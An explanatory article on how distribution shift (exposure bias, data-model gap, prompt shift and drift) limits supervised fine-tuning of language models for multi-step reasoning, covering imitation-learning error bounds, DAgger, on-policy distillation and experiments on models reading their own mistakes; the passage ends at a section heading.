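# Distribution shift in supervised fine-tuning for multi-step reasoning, and the limits it sets on alignment by demonstration

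## What is supervised fine-tuning on reasoning traces, and where does the mismatch arise?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) further trains a language model on a fixed set of example responses, called demonstrations, so that the model becomes more likely to produce responses like them. People write some demonstrations, but a stronger model typically writes those for reasoning tasks. SFT is part of post-training, the stage that follows a model's general training on a very large body of text. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes SFT as the basic method for aligning models with human intent through demonstrations. Aligning a model here means getting it to behave as its developers intend, both in its reasoning (sound steps, right answers) and in its conduct (following instructions, declining to help with serious harm).

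The method often works well. Yu and colleagues cite several studies in which fewer than 1,000 carefully chosen examples were enough to bring out reasoning ability. *On-Policy Distillation*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that SFT on 400,000 prompts brought a model with 8 billion parameters to 60% on a hard high-school mathematics contest. But a drawback of SFT is that it teaches a model to continue text that someone else wrote, while in use the model has to continue its own text.

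### How a model writes, and what SFT changes

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word, a number or a punctuation mark. At each position the model takes the prefix, which is the prompt plus everything written so far, and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A sampling procedure picks one token and adds it to the prefix, and the computation runs again. Researchers call the model, seen as a rule that turns prefixes into probabilities, a policy. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, which *RASFT* (2026), a paper on SFT for reasoning, writes as

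$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Here x is the prompt, y the response, y_t its token at position t, y_{<t} the tokens before it, and θ the parameters that training adjusts.

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the written working that comes before the final answer. It consists of ordinary tokens, so each step joins the prefix and every later step depends on it. Traces are useful because the model can build on intermediate results, but this dependence also makes them fragile. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) point out in *Let's Verify Step by Step* that one logical error can derail a much longer solution.

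SFT adjusts θ to make the demonstrated tokens more probable. If a star marks text that comes from the demonstration, the loss (the quantity that training reduces) is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y^*)} \left[ \sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t}) \right].$$

To compute the loss, we sum the log-probabilities the model assigns to each demonstrated token given the demonstrated prefix, change the sign, and average over the training set. With natural logarithms, a token the model gave probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and a token it gave probability 0.05 adds about 3.

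The star on the prefix matters as much as the star on the token, because it means the prefix also comes from the demonstration. The demonstration is complete before training starts, so the model does not have to write anything. Training scores the model's prediction at each position given the text the demonstrator wrote before it, which is known as teacher forcing. Shen, Qin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* that the next input is the correct token however wrong the model's prediction was, so a bad prediction adds to the loss only at its own position.

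### A slip in line two

Take this problem. A baker fills 7 trays with 12 rolls each, sells 36 rolls and packs the rest in bags of 4. How many bags does the baker fill? A demonstration might run:

> 7 × 12 = 84 rolls.
> 84 − 36 = 48 rolls left.
> 48 ÷ 4 = 12.
> Answer: 12 bags.

Training raises the probability of "48" after "84 − 36 =", of "12" after "48 ÷ 4 =", and so on down the page. Suppose that by the end the model gives "48" a probability of 0.95 and "58", the result of forgetting the borrowed ten, a probability of 0.04. The loss at that position is then only about 0.05, which looks like success. In use, though, about one response in 25 will begin:

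> 7 × 12 = 84 rolls.
> 84 − 36 = 58 rolls left.

No demonstration contained this prefix, so training never scored what the model would write after it. The continuation most like the demonstrations is to divide by 4 as usual, which gives 14.5 bags. A careful person would take the half bag as a sign of a mistake and go back, but clean demonstrations contain no examples of going back.

*Harness-Aware Distillation for Small Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that changing the model's behaviour at a prefix the demonstrator never produces does not change the teacher-forced loss, because no term in the loss covers that prefix. The model may still behave well there, because the same parameters serve all prefixes and it may have learned to check its work in earlier training. Some training sets also include mistakes along with their corrections, and Yu and colleagues cite evidence that this may help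 a model learn to verify and backtrack.

### Three mismatches, and drift

"Distribution shift" is a loose term, and writers on SFT use it for at least three different things.

The baker's problem illustrates exposure bias, the mismatch between the correct prefixes a model sees in training and the prefixes it generates in use, which may contain errors. *Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (2026) credits the idea to two 2015 papers, by Bengio and colleagues and by Ranzato and colleagues, so it is much older than reasoning models. *Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026) concludes that a higher likelihood on correct prefixes does not necessarily improve behaviour on the prefixes the model itself produces.

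Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Backtracking When It Strays*, tried to measure the mismatch. They took a small model (the student) that had already been through SFT on another model's (the teacher's) traces, and compared its next-token probabilities given its own traces as context with those given the teacher's. The difference generally grew as the traces got longer. This is good evidence that the two kinds of context diverge. It is weaker evidence that the student reasons worse in its own contexts, because next-token probabilities will differ between any two different texts.

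Exposure bias would also be harmless if the student matched the teacher at every possible prefix, because it would not matter which prefixes training had used. *Harness-Aware Distillation* therefore argues that the choice of prefixes matters in practice because of the errors that remain when data are finite, the model is limited or the optimization is imperfect. In its example, the student is perfect at one of two prefixes and has an excess loss of δ at the other. The average excess loss is εδ if the second prefix occurs with a small probability ε, and δ/2 if it occurs half the time. With ε at 0.01, the same flaw adds fifty times as much to the average in the second case. A weakness that has little effect on the average loss over the teacher's prefixes can therefore matter a good deal on the student's, and such errors may compound over a long trace.

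The data-model gap, by contrast, is how unlikely the demonstrations are under the model before it trains on them. We can measure it as the SFT loss at the first step. Someone might solve the baker's problem by writing "Let b be the number of bags; then 4b + 36 = 84." That is correct, but a model that usually works line by line may give it a tiny probability. *RASFT* notes that an expert's trace is only one of the possible routes to a solution. The gap matters because, as Thinking Machines explains, the less likely the model was to write a demonstrated token, the harder the update pushes towards that token. It can even outweigh correctness. Yu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Chandra and colleagues in which training on traces paraphrased by a language model, some with errors, could work better than training on traces constructed by hand.

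Prompt shift is present before the model writes anything, because the problems or situations it meets in use differ from those in the training set. For example, a model trained on problems about bakers and trays might get a question about tax, or a baker problem that includes an irrelevant number.

It is easy to see why people confuse prompt shift with exposure bias. A prefix contains both the prompt and the model's own text, so either mismatch can produce an unfamiliar prefix. Statisticians would class both as covariate shift, a change in the inputs that leaves the right output for each input as it was. A formula from Shen and colleagues pulls the two apart. They define the ideal policy as the one that maximizes

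$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim P_{\text{use}}}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\,[R^*(x,y)],$$

where P_use is the distribution of prompts in use and R* is true human utility, which nobody can observe directly. (Put the developers' intentions in place of R* and this becomes alignment in the sense used here.) The first average runs over prompts in use, the second over responses that the model itself writes. SFT takes both its prompts and its responses from a dataset instead. Swapping the prompts creates prompt shift, and swapping the responses creates exposure bias.

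The three mismatches can also occur separately. Before their main experiments, Lightman and colleagues sampled solutions from their own base model, kept those with the correct final answer, and fine-tuned the model on them for one epoch to teach it a step-by-step format. This leaves little data-model gap because the model wrote the training data. Exposure bias remains because the filter removes most traces with uncorrected mistakes. The data also don't help with kinds of prompts that are missing from the training set.

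Unlike all of these, drift is how far training has moved the model from its starting behaviour. Any learning involves some drift, but it becomes a problem when it erodes skills that the developers wanted to keep. For example, when Thinking Machines trained an assistant model on internal company documents, the training weakened behaviour that the model had learned earlier. A wide data-model gap tends to cause drift because it forces large updates. However, the gap depends only on the data and the starting model, while drift also depends on how long and how intensively developers train the model.

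### On-policy data and the two directions of KL

On-policy data is text sampled from the model being trained, and off-policy data is text from any other source. Thinking Machines compares learning from off-policy data to watching a chess grandmaster, whose moves are excellent but come in positions that a novice will rarely reach. SFT normally uses off-policy data, though the loss doesn't require it, as the example from Lightman and colleagues shows. Strictly speaking, a model's own samples become off-policy once training has changed the model, so fully on-policy methods keep drawing new ones. One such method is on-policy distillation, in which the student writes and a teacher scores each token.

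To say how far apart two policies are, researchers mostly use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For distributions P and Q,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{x} P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

The KL divergence is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise, and it depends on which distribution comes first. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Jin, Min and colleagues, 2026) defines the forward KL, KL(teacher‖student), as the version that averages over the teacher's distribution, and the reverse KL, KL(student‖teacher), as the one that averages over the student's.

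Suppose the second line of the baker's solution opens with a verb. The teacher is split between "Subtract" and "Remove", which are equally good, and almost never writes "Add", which is wrong. Compare two students:

| | Subtract | Remove | Add | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.01 | | |
| Narrow student | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.59 | 0.63 |
| Spread-out student | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.36 | 0.91 |

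Forward KL ranks the spread-out student as much closer to the teacher, even though that student makes the wrong move a third of the time. It heavily penalizes the narrow student for giving "Remove" almost no probability. Reverse KL ranks the narrow student as closer, because it mainly penalizes a student for writing what the teacher would not, and penalizes it little for never using some good options. Jin and colleagues use the standard terms, mode-covering for forward KL and mode-seeking for reverse KL.

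SFT on a teacher's samples minimizes the forward KL from teacher to student, because the expected loss equals that KL plus the teacher's entropy, which training the student cannot change. The direction of the KL can be chosen separately from the source of the prefixes. Wang and colleagues follow the usual arrangement, pairing forward KL with the teacher's prefixes and reverse KL with the student's. Jin and colleagues, however, add a forward KL term on text the student wrote, at positions where the teacher's predictions are uncertain.

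The direction of the KL divergence can have a large effect. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared the two directions on a model with 3 billion parameters, holding the other settings fixed. On a task that required learning facts from the news, forward KL reached 38% accuracy and reverse KL 11%. On a tool-use task, where the model already had some ability, forward KL reached 66% and reverse KL 56%. These results cover only one small model and two tasks, but the pattern makes sense. Reverse KL averages over what the student already writes, so it provides little training signal for a new fact that the student never writes.

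### Four tests

Experiments on SFT often use the benchmarks AIME, MATH500 and GPQA-Diamond. AIME is a mathematics contest that the Mathematical Association of America runs for strong American high-school students. It has 15 questions to be solved in three hours, each answered with a whole number from 0 to 999. MATH500 consists of 500 competition problems that Lightman and colleagues held out from a larger set called MATH. GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which are the hardest part of a larger set. On that larger set, skilled non-experts with web access scored 34% and specialists scored 65%, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026).

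The best models score close to the maximum on these three benchmarks. Vals AI's *AIME* (2026) lists a top score of 98%, Artificial Analysis' *MATH-500 Benchmark* lists 99%, and Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) lists 95%. The benchmarks still distinguish between the smaller models that researchers usually use for training experiments, but AIME has only 30 questions a year across its two versions, so one question is worth more than three percentage points.

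IFEval (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023, *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*) tests whether a model follows plain instructions. Its 541 prompts use 25 kinds of instruction that a simple program can check, such as a minimum number of words or a ban on commas. A model can do well on the other three tests and still fail this one, which is why Thinking Machines used it to measure how much of its assistant's ability to follow instructions was lost by training on the company documents.

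## How fast do errors build up in theory?

The simplest estimate treats a reasoning trace as a chain of t steps, each independently correct with probability p. The chance of an error-free trace is then p^t, which shrinks exponentially with length. A model that gets 99.9% of its steps right will complete 1,000 steps without an error in only 37% of runs.

The estimate assumes a constant error rate, so step 900 is exactly as safe as step 1. It also assumes that the model never recovers, so one slip spoils the whole run. To see how much recovery matters, count the steps lost instead of the clean runs. Let ε be the error rate and H the horizon, meaning the number of steps. The first error comes at step t with probability ε(1−ε)^{t−1}, and a model that never recovers then loses that step and all the later ones. On average it loses

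$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}(H-t+1)$$

steps, which is about 368 when ε is 0.1% and H is 1,000. If each error takes five steps to repair, the same model makes about one error per run and loses about 5 steps. With the error rate still at 0.1%, other lengths give:

| Steps in the task | Runs without an error | Steps lost, no recovery | Steps lost, five-step repair |
|---|---|---|---|
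| 100 | 90% | 4.9 | 0.5 |
| 200 | 82% | 19 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 368 | 5 |
| 10,000 | under 0.01% | about 9,000 | 50 |

Without recovery, going from 100 steps to 200 nearly quadruples the loss. With recovery it only doubles.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, object to the constant error rate. They divide the n tokens of a response into k key tokens, on which correctness really depends, and the rest, which become nearly certain given enough context. In the baker's problem the "48" after the equals sign is a key token and the word "rolls" is not. Their formula is

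$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^{k}\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}.$$

Suppose a 1,000-token response has 20 key tokens, each with a 1% error rate, and the other tokens are safe. The response will be correct 82% of the time. If every token had the same error rate instead, doubling the length would cut this to 67%. If the extra text adds only eight key tokens, the figure is 75%, and if it adds none, it stays at 82%. Arbuzov and colleagues expect the number of key tokens to grow more slowly than response length, which would make the decay much gentler than exponential. The formula still has no term for recovery, and its accuracy depends on the guess about how the number of key tokens grows.

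### The quadratic bound

The more careful theory comes from imitation learning, the study of learning tasks from an expert's demonstrations. The basic method, behaviour cloning, trains a policy to predict the expert's action in each situation, or state, in the demonstrations. SFT is behaviour cloning in which the state is the prefix and the action is the next token.

*An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes a program that learned to steer in a racing game from recordings of a human driver. Eventually the program makes a small steering error and the car leaves the middle of the road. The recordings contain few images from that position, so the next decision is more likely to be wrong, and the car often ends up off the road. The program failed three or four times a lap, and adding more recordings did not fix the problem.

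Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how fast errors can build up in the worst case. Suppose the expert always takes the same action in a given state, and each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1. Let ε_t be the probability that the cloned policy disagrees with the expert at step t, in states the expert reaches, and let ε be the average of ε_t over the H steps.

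Until the first disagreement the two have taken the same actions, so the policy is still in the expert's states and ε_t still applies. The first disagreement therefore comes at step t with probability at most ε_t. After that the policy may be in states that training never covered, so assume the worst, which is that it loses all the remaining steps. Writing J for the total expected cost, π for the policy and π* for the expert, we get

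$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^*) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{H} \varepsilon_t\,(H-t+1) \;\le\; H\sum_{t=1}^{H}\varepsilon_t \;=\; H^2\varepsilon.$$

One factor of H is the number of chances to make a mistake, and the other is the number of steps that a single mistake can spoil. In ordinary classification, where one prediction does not affect the next input, the expected number of mistakes would be only Hε.

Errors do build up this fast in some problems. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a formula for the number of mistakes in one example, due to Kääriäinen, where a model predicts each item of a sequence from the previous one. At an error rate of 0.1%, the formula gives about 284 mistakes in 1,000 steps.

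Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* that behaviour cloning is perfect after a single demonstration on Ross and Bagnell's own example, so the example is not hard for every learner. They constructed a harder case, where the learner has to guess in states it never met in training. In this case, with N demonstrations and |S| states, every learner loses at least on the order of |S|H²/N, even if it can consult the expert during training.

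### DAgger and recoverability

If training never covers the learner's own states, an obvious remedy is to collect data there. DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), the algorithm that Ross and colleagues proposed, does this in rounds:

1. Train a first policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the current policy act, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what it would do in each of those states. Record the answers without carrying them out, so that the policy lives with the consequences of its own choices.
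4. Add the answers to the data from all earlier rounds, and train a new policy on the whole collection.
5. Go back to step 2. After the last round, keep the policy that did best on validation.

In the early rounds the expert may make some of the decisions, because a poor policy reaches states that a better one would never reach. Keeping the old data stops the policy from forgetting what it learned. Bagnell reports that in the racing game DAgger soon brought failures close to zero with the same number of examples from the expert.

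The guarantee for DAgger depends on two quantities. One is the error rate ε, now measured in the learner's own states. The other, u, is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The proof uses a series of hybrids that follow the learner for the first t steps and the expert from then on. Moving the handover one step later changes a single decision. That decision is wrong with probability ε on average, and costs at most u when it is. Adding up all H moves gives

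$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uH\varepsilon.$$

DAgger's bound also has a constant term, and its ε is the error of the best single policy on the data from all the rounds.

The quantity u measures how hard it is to recover from a mistake. If the expert can get back on course within a few steps, u is a small constant and the loss grows only linearly with the horizon. With u at 5, ε at 0.1% and 1,000 steps, the bound is 5 lost steps, as in the earlier calculation. If a mistake can't be repaired, u can be as large as H, which makes the bound quadratic again. In the baker's problem, an expert who takes over at "58 rolls left" can redo the subtraction, so u is small. If a software agent has deleted the only copy of a file, even an expert can't help much, so u is large.

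A small u is not enough if ε stays large. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) applies DAgger's reasoning to on-policy distillation. It warns that even a capable teacher can mislead the student after a faulty prefix, and that the student may be unable to learn what the teacher recommends.

### When length does no harm

These results made behaviour cloning look inherently worse than interaction on long tasks. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that under certain conditions the guarantee for cloning need not get worse with the horizon at all:

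- Training uses the log loss, which is the ordinary SFT loss.
- The same parameters serve every position in the sequence.
- The policies that training can choose from, the class Π, include the expert. Theorists call this realizability.
- The total reward for a run lies between 0 and R however long the run is, as when a solution scores 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

With n demonstrations from a deterministic expert, the cloned policy then falls short of the expert's expected reward by at most

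$$8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

with probability at least 1 − δ, where |Π| is the number of policies in the class. H does not appear. For a class of a million policies, with R at 1 and δ at 5%, about 14,000 demonstrations keep the shortfall to one percentage point, whether a solution takes 100 steps or 10,000. (A neural network has no such finite count, but similar bounds exist for infinite classes.)

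The explanation begins with the log loss. Since it sums over all the tokens of a demonstration, minimizing it selects the policy that makes the complete demonstrations most probable. By a standard result in statistics, this brings the student's distribution close to the expert's in squared Hellinger distance,

$$D_H^2(P,Q) = \sum_{y}\left(\sqrt{P(y)}-\sqrt{Q(y)}\right)^2,$$

where y runs over whole sequences. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 2 if they have no sequence in common. With high probability it is at most 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n. The length drops out because each demonstration counts as one draw from a distribution over sequences.

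We can now use the distance to bound the student's shortfall in performance. Suppose that for a given problem the expert always writes the same solution, and the student reproduces it token for token with probability q. The squared distance is then 2 − 2√q, which is never less than 1 − q. The student departs from the expert's solution with probability 1 − q, and a departure lowers the reward by at most R, so the shortfall is at most R times the squared distance. (The general theorem has 4R in place of R.) The probability of a departure is the same whether we check along the expert's text or the student's, because the two texts are identical up to the first departure. This is how Foster and colleagues get from the expert's prefixes to the student's without adding a factor of H.

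This is consistent with the arithmetic of p^t. If each token independently has a 0.1% chance of error, 63% of 1,000-token outputs will contain at least one error. The theorem limits the chance of an error anywhere in the sequence, given n demonstrations. For that chance to hold steady as sequences get longer, errors must either become rarer per token or cluster in the same few sequences, and neither can happen if the error rate is constant and errors are independent.

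Shared parameters matter because log|Π| reflects how much there is to learn. If every position had its own rule, log|Π| would grow in proportion to H, and the bound would grow with it. The H² result of Rajaraman and colleagues comes from such a setting, so the two results are compatible. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, share parameters across positions, and Foster and colleagues found no general advantage for interaction with such policies. They proved that when rewards come at every step, no method can beat the rate of cloning on every problem, even if mistakes are easy to repair.

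When demonstrations are sampled from a language model, the expert is stochastic, and the shortfall shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations. If the total reward is capped, the guarantee still does not depend on H.

The experiments in the same paper gave mixed results. When a network learned to control a simulated walker or play an Atari game, its shortfall did not grow significantly as the horizon went from 50 to 500 steps. But when a small GPT-2 model learned from another such model to complete strings of brackets, the shortfall grew with the number of brackets left to write. Foster and colleagues attribute this to longer strings needing a more complex policy, and the size of the expert's weights, a rough proxy for complexity, also grew with length. Their explanation is plausible, but it makes the theorem less reassuring for reasoning, where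 longer problems also tend to be harder.

### When the student cannot match the teacher

Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, drop the condition that the class contains the expert. Some student in the class is then the closest to the teacher, at a squared Hellinger distance that no amount of training can reduce. They ask how much further away the student that training selects can be:

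$$D_H^2(\hat\pi,\pi^*) \;\le\; C\cdot\min_{\pi\in\Pi}D_H^2(\pi,\pi^*) \;+\; \text{(a term that vanishes with more data)}.$$

Here π̂ is the trained student. They show that, for the SFT loss, the factor C can grow in proportion to H. Even if the best possible distance is only 0.0001, the trained student's distance over 1,000 tokens can be on the order of 0.1. More demonstrations won't help, because the loss itself is lower for the wrong student.

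For example, student A matches the teacher except in one sequence in 10,000, where it gives every token a third of the probability that the teacher does. This adds about 1.1 to A's log loss for each of the 1,000 tokens in that sequence, or 0.11 per sequence on average. Student B is slightly off in every sequence, which adds an average of 0.10 per sequence. B has the lower loss, so SFT selects it, even though its distribution over whole sequences may be hundreds of times further from the teacher's than A's is.

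C grows at most roughly in proportion to H, far slower than exponentially, as long as no student gives a token vastly less probability than the teacher does. If a student gives zero probability to something the teacher occasionally writes, C has no limit.

Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that changing the token-level loss cannot remove the problem in general. Their theorem covers any method that fixes the policy one position at a time, using the teacher's behaviour up to that position and the method's own earlier choices. This includes some online methods, such as forward training, an older relative of DAgger in which the learner takes all the steps before each position and the teacher demonstrates the next one. Training in the learner's own states therefore does not always fix the problem. However, the example behind this theorem has no shared parameters, and its best student is only 2^−H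 away from the teacher, so even multiplying that distance by 1,000 leaves almost nothing. The result for the ordinary SFT loss is more worrying because it allows larger distances.

The demonstrations contain enough information to avoid this growth. The ρ-estimator, which compares candidate students with one another on whole sequences, keeps C constant at any horizon without consulting the teacher again, but it requires far too much computation to be practical. Rohatgi and colleagues show that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm working from demonstrations alone can keep C constant, even for a simple class of models. They leave open whether other forms of interaction with the teacher could overcome this limit.

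### When the teacher is noisy

On-policy distillation often beats SFT even when student and teacher have the same architecture, so that the student could in principle represent the teacher. Foster and colleagues' theorem gives no reason to expect this. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, propose that the reason is noise. In their model the teacher follows an ideal policy π* most of the time, but with probability η it draws its next token from a noise distribution ν:

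$$\pi^*_\eta = (1-\eta)\,\pi^* + \eta\,\nu.$$

The student's task is to match the ideal policy, although it only ever sees the noisy one.

When a student learns from fixed demonstrations, noise at rate η multiplies the error bound, and with it the number of demonstrations needed, by about (1−η)^{−(H+2)}. Sriraman and colleagues prove that this exponential growth is unavoidable in the worst case. Over 1,000 steps, 0.1% noise multiplies the number needed by 2.7, and 1% noise multiplies it by about 24,000. The p^t argument applies to the teacher too. At 1% noise, only about one demonstration in 23,000 reaches the end without a noisy token, so the data contain hardly any evidence of what the ideal policy does late in a clean solution.

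A student that can consult the teacher writes the solution itself and asks the teacher at each step, so it doesn't have to wait for a clean demonstration. Each answer follows the ideal policy with probability at least 1 − η, however far along the solution is, and the noise averages out over many queries. When the ideal policy is deterministic, the corresponding factor is (1−η)^{−2}, or 1.02 for 1% noise. For ideal policies in general, the number of rounds grows no faster than H², which is still an exponential improvement.

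The theory again assumes that the student can represent the ideal policy. It also assumes either that the noise is known, or that the ideal policy is deterministic and the noise is neither too frequent nor too concentrated. If a teacher made the same mistake more often than not, the method would treat that mistake as the ideal action.

In a test on adding 31 numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 7, the teacher had a 20% chance of making an error at each token of its working, and everything after its first error was random. SFT learned nothing, and neither did standard on-policy distillation, even after more than a million queries. Sriraman and colleagues' own variant reached perfect accuracy. It differs from the standard method mainly in that the student always writes its most probable token during training instead of sampling. Interaction alone was evidently not enough, at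 least with this much noise. When the teacher made no errors, SFT learned fastest, as Foster and colleagues' theorem would suggest.

### A small student and a large teacher

In reasoning SFT, the student is often much smaller than the model that generated its traces. Most of Foster and colleagues' conditions hold in this case: training uses the log loss, the student shares parameters across positions, and the reward is capped because the final answer is graded right or wrong. But realizability fails, because a small network generally cannot reproduce all the probabilities of a much larger one. Bagnell already considered this assumption too strict for most learning problems, and Rohatgi and colleagues name distillation from a powerful teacher into a weaker student as a case where it fails. Song and Zheng describe related evidence from distillation on general text, where, at a fixed student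 size and training budget, improving the teacher helped the student up to a point and then made it worse.

Rohatgi and colleagues' analysis therefore fits best. Under it, the error factor can grow in proportion to the length of the trace, though it may not in a particular case. Hellinger distance is also a stricter standard than most users need. A student that words its steps differently from the teacher but reaches the same answers is far from the teacher in Hellinger distance, yet loses no reward.

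In one experiment, Sriraman and colleagues tested such a pair directly. A student with 270 million parameters learned from a teacher with 1 billion, and they measured performance on GSM-8K, a set of school-level word problems. The teacher solved about 60% of them with normal sampling. With no noise added, every on-policy method clearly beat SFT, as expected if the student's limited capacity were the problem. However, ordinary sampling already makes a teacher somewhat noisy, and the experiment covered only one pair of models.

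The effect of the teacher's noise depends on the data. By Sriraman and colleagues' formula, it becomes serious once the noise rate η is well above 1/H, where H is the trace length. For a 1,000-token trace, 1/H is 0.1% per token. Developers who discard traces with wrong answers remove many of those spoiled by noise.

The assumption of no recovery is too pessimistic for a teacher that checks its work, so u is probably small in mathematics. It is less certain that the student can recover. Assuming a constant error rate could overstate or understate how fast errors build up. Arbuzov and colleagues' key tokens imply that most of a long trace is safer than the average suggests, while the racing game suggests that one mistake makes the next more likely. Finding out which effect is larger requires measurements on language models.

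## Do language models get worse when they read their own mistakes?

Researchers proposed fixes for exposure bias well before anyone had measured how much harm it does. In 2015, Bengio and colleagues introduced scheduled sampling. At each position in a training text, the method randomly gives the model either the correct previous word or a word the model has just predicted. Early in training the input is nearly always the correct word, and the share of predicted words gradually rises. Unlike DAgger, scheduled sampling has no expert to say what should follow the model's word, so the target is still the next word of the original text, even if it no longer fits. Ranzato and colleagues instead proposed reinforcement learning, in which the model writes the text itself and training rewards good results.

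He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, questioned whether the problem was serious enough to need fixing. They trained a transformer on Wikipedia articles with ordinary teacher forcing, then had it continue prefixes from real articles and prefixes it had written itself. If errors compound, the real prefixes should lead to much better text, and their advantage should grow with length. The automatic quality scores differed by about 1% at most, with no clear growth as the prefixes went from 20 words to 60. On a scale of 0 to 5, human judges gave the continuations an average of 3.61 after real 60-word prefixes and 3.59 after the model's own.

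Shuffling the words of a real prefix did more damage, lowering one score by 6 to 10%, but the damage faded as the model generated more text. Tianxing He and colleagues called this self-recovery and suggested that it stops errors from accumulating.

Recovering from a mistake is easy in Wikipedia prose, though. An article can continue in many ways, so a false date three lines up hardly affects the quality of the next sentence. In the baker's problem, a wrong subtraction makes every later step that depends on it wrong. He et al. also concede that a model that ignored its context entirely would pass their test.

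### Excess accumulated error

Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, built a measure out of the imitation-learning bounds. It compares the model with an oracle, an ideal writer whose next-word probabilities are taken as correct. The error at a given prefix is the KL divergence from the oracle's next-word distribution to the model's. Let ε be the average error per step on prefixes the oracle wrote, and R(l) the total error over l steps on prefixes the model wrote. If the model did equally well on both, R(l) would be lε. The excess accumulated error is the percentage by which the real total exceeds that:

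$$\%\text{ExAccErr}(l) = \frac{R(l) - l\,\varepsilon}{l\,\varepsilon}\times 100.$$

With ε at 0.2, for example, 100 steps should produce a total error of 20. If the total is 28, the excess is 40%.

Arora and colleagues tested the smallest GPT-2 model on completions of up to 512 tokens, with a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text standing in for the oracle. The excess grew with length, reaching 39% with ordinary sampling and at least 61% when the model always chose its most probable token, which also made the text far more repetitive. Errors did accumulate, but far more slowly than in the worst case of Ross and Bagnell's bound, where the excess at 512 tokens would be about 51,000%.

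He and colleagues had made a similar comparison of next-word predictions and found a gap of only 1 to 3%. Part of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of measure. KL divergence has no upper limit, so a few words to which the model gives almost no probability can dominate the total, whereas He and colleagues used capped distances. Arora and colleagues also used much longer texts, and their oracle is itself a language model, which may be unreliable on strange or repetitive text. Researchers still use the measure. For example, *DistillLens* (Dhakal, Jinadu and colleagues, 2026) used it to compare ways of training small students.

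### A dictionary and a running sum

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge and in which every step is plainly right or wrong. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of 100 common five-letter words a whole number from −99 to 99. In each turn, the user names one word, and the model looks up its number, adds it to the running total and reports the result. If the first two words are "alarm", worth 88, and "coach", worth −31, the right answers are 88 and then 57.

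The main experiments used Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion, which had to answer without writing out intermediate steps. All but the two smallest got the first step right almost every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. By the p^t formula, a model with a constant error rate of 1% per turn would take 69 turns to reach that failure rate.

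Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation went on. Sinha and colleagues count a turn as correct if the model adds the right number to its own previous total, so one wrong total doesn't by itself make later turns count as wrong.

Accuracy could have fallen because the conversation grew longer. To test this, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, accuracy was still lower than at the start, which is the effect of length alone. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as the share of errors rose, an effect they call self-conditioning. They present the turn-100 results as graphs, without exact percentages.

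Larger models handled long histories better, but not histories that contained errors. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3 model, each with more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history had no errors, but their accuracy dropped as errors were added.

With thinking switched on, however, the Qwen3 models write a long reasoning trace before each answer, and they were about as accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all right. Thinking also let models do far more in a single turn. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude Sonnet 4 could add up 432, while DeepSeek-V3, without writing out any working, failed after a few. To add up 2,176 numbers with 80% accuracy without correcting any mistakes, GPT-5 would need an error rate of about one in 10,000 steps.

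Self-conditioning may also affect practical work. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures of AI agents and judged that similar behaviour appeared in about 20% of the failures on GAIA (research questions), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text). They note that such judgements are subjective.

### Unfamiliar text or a bad example?

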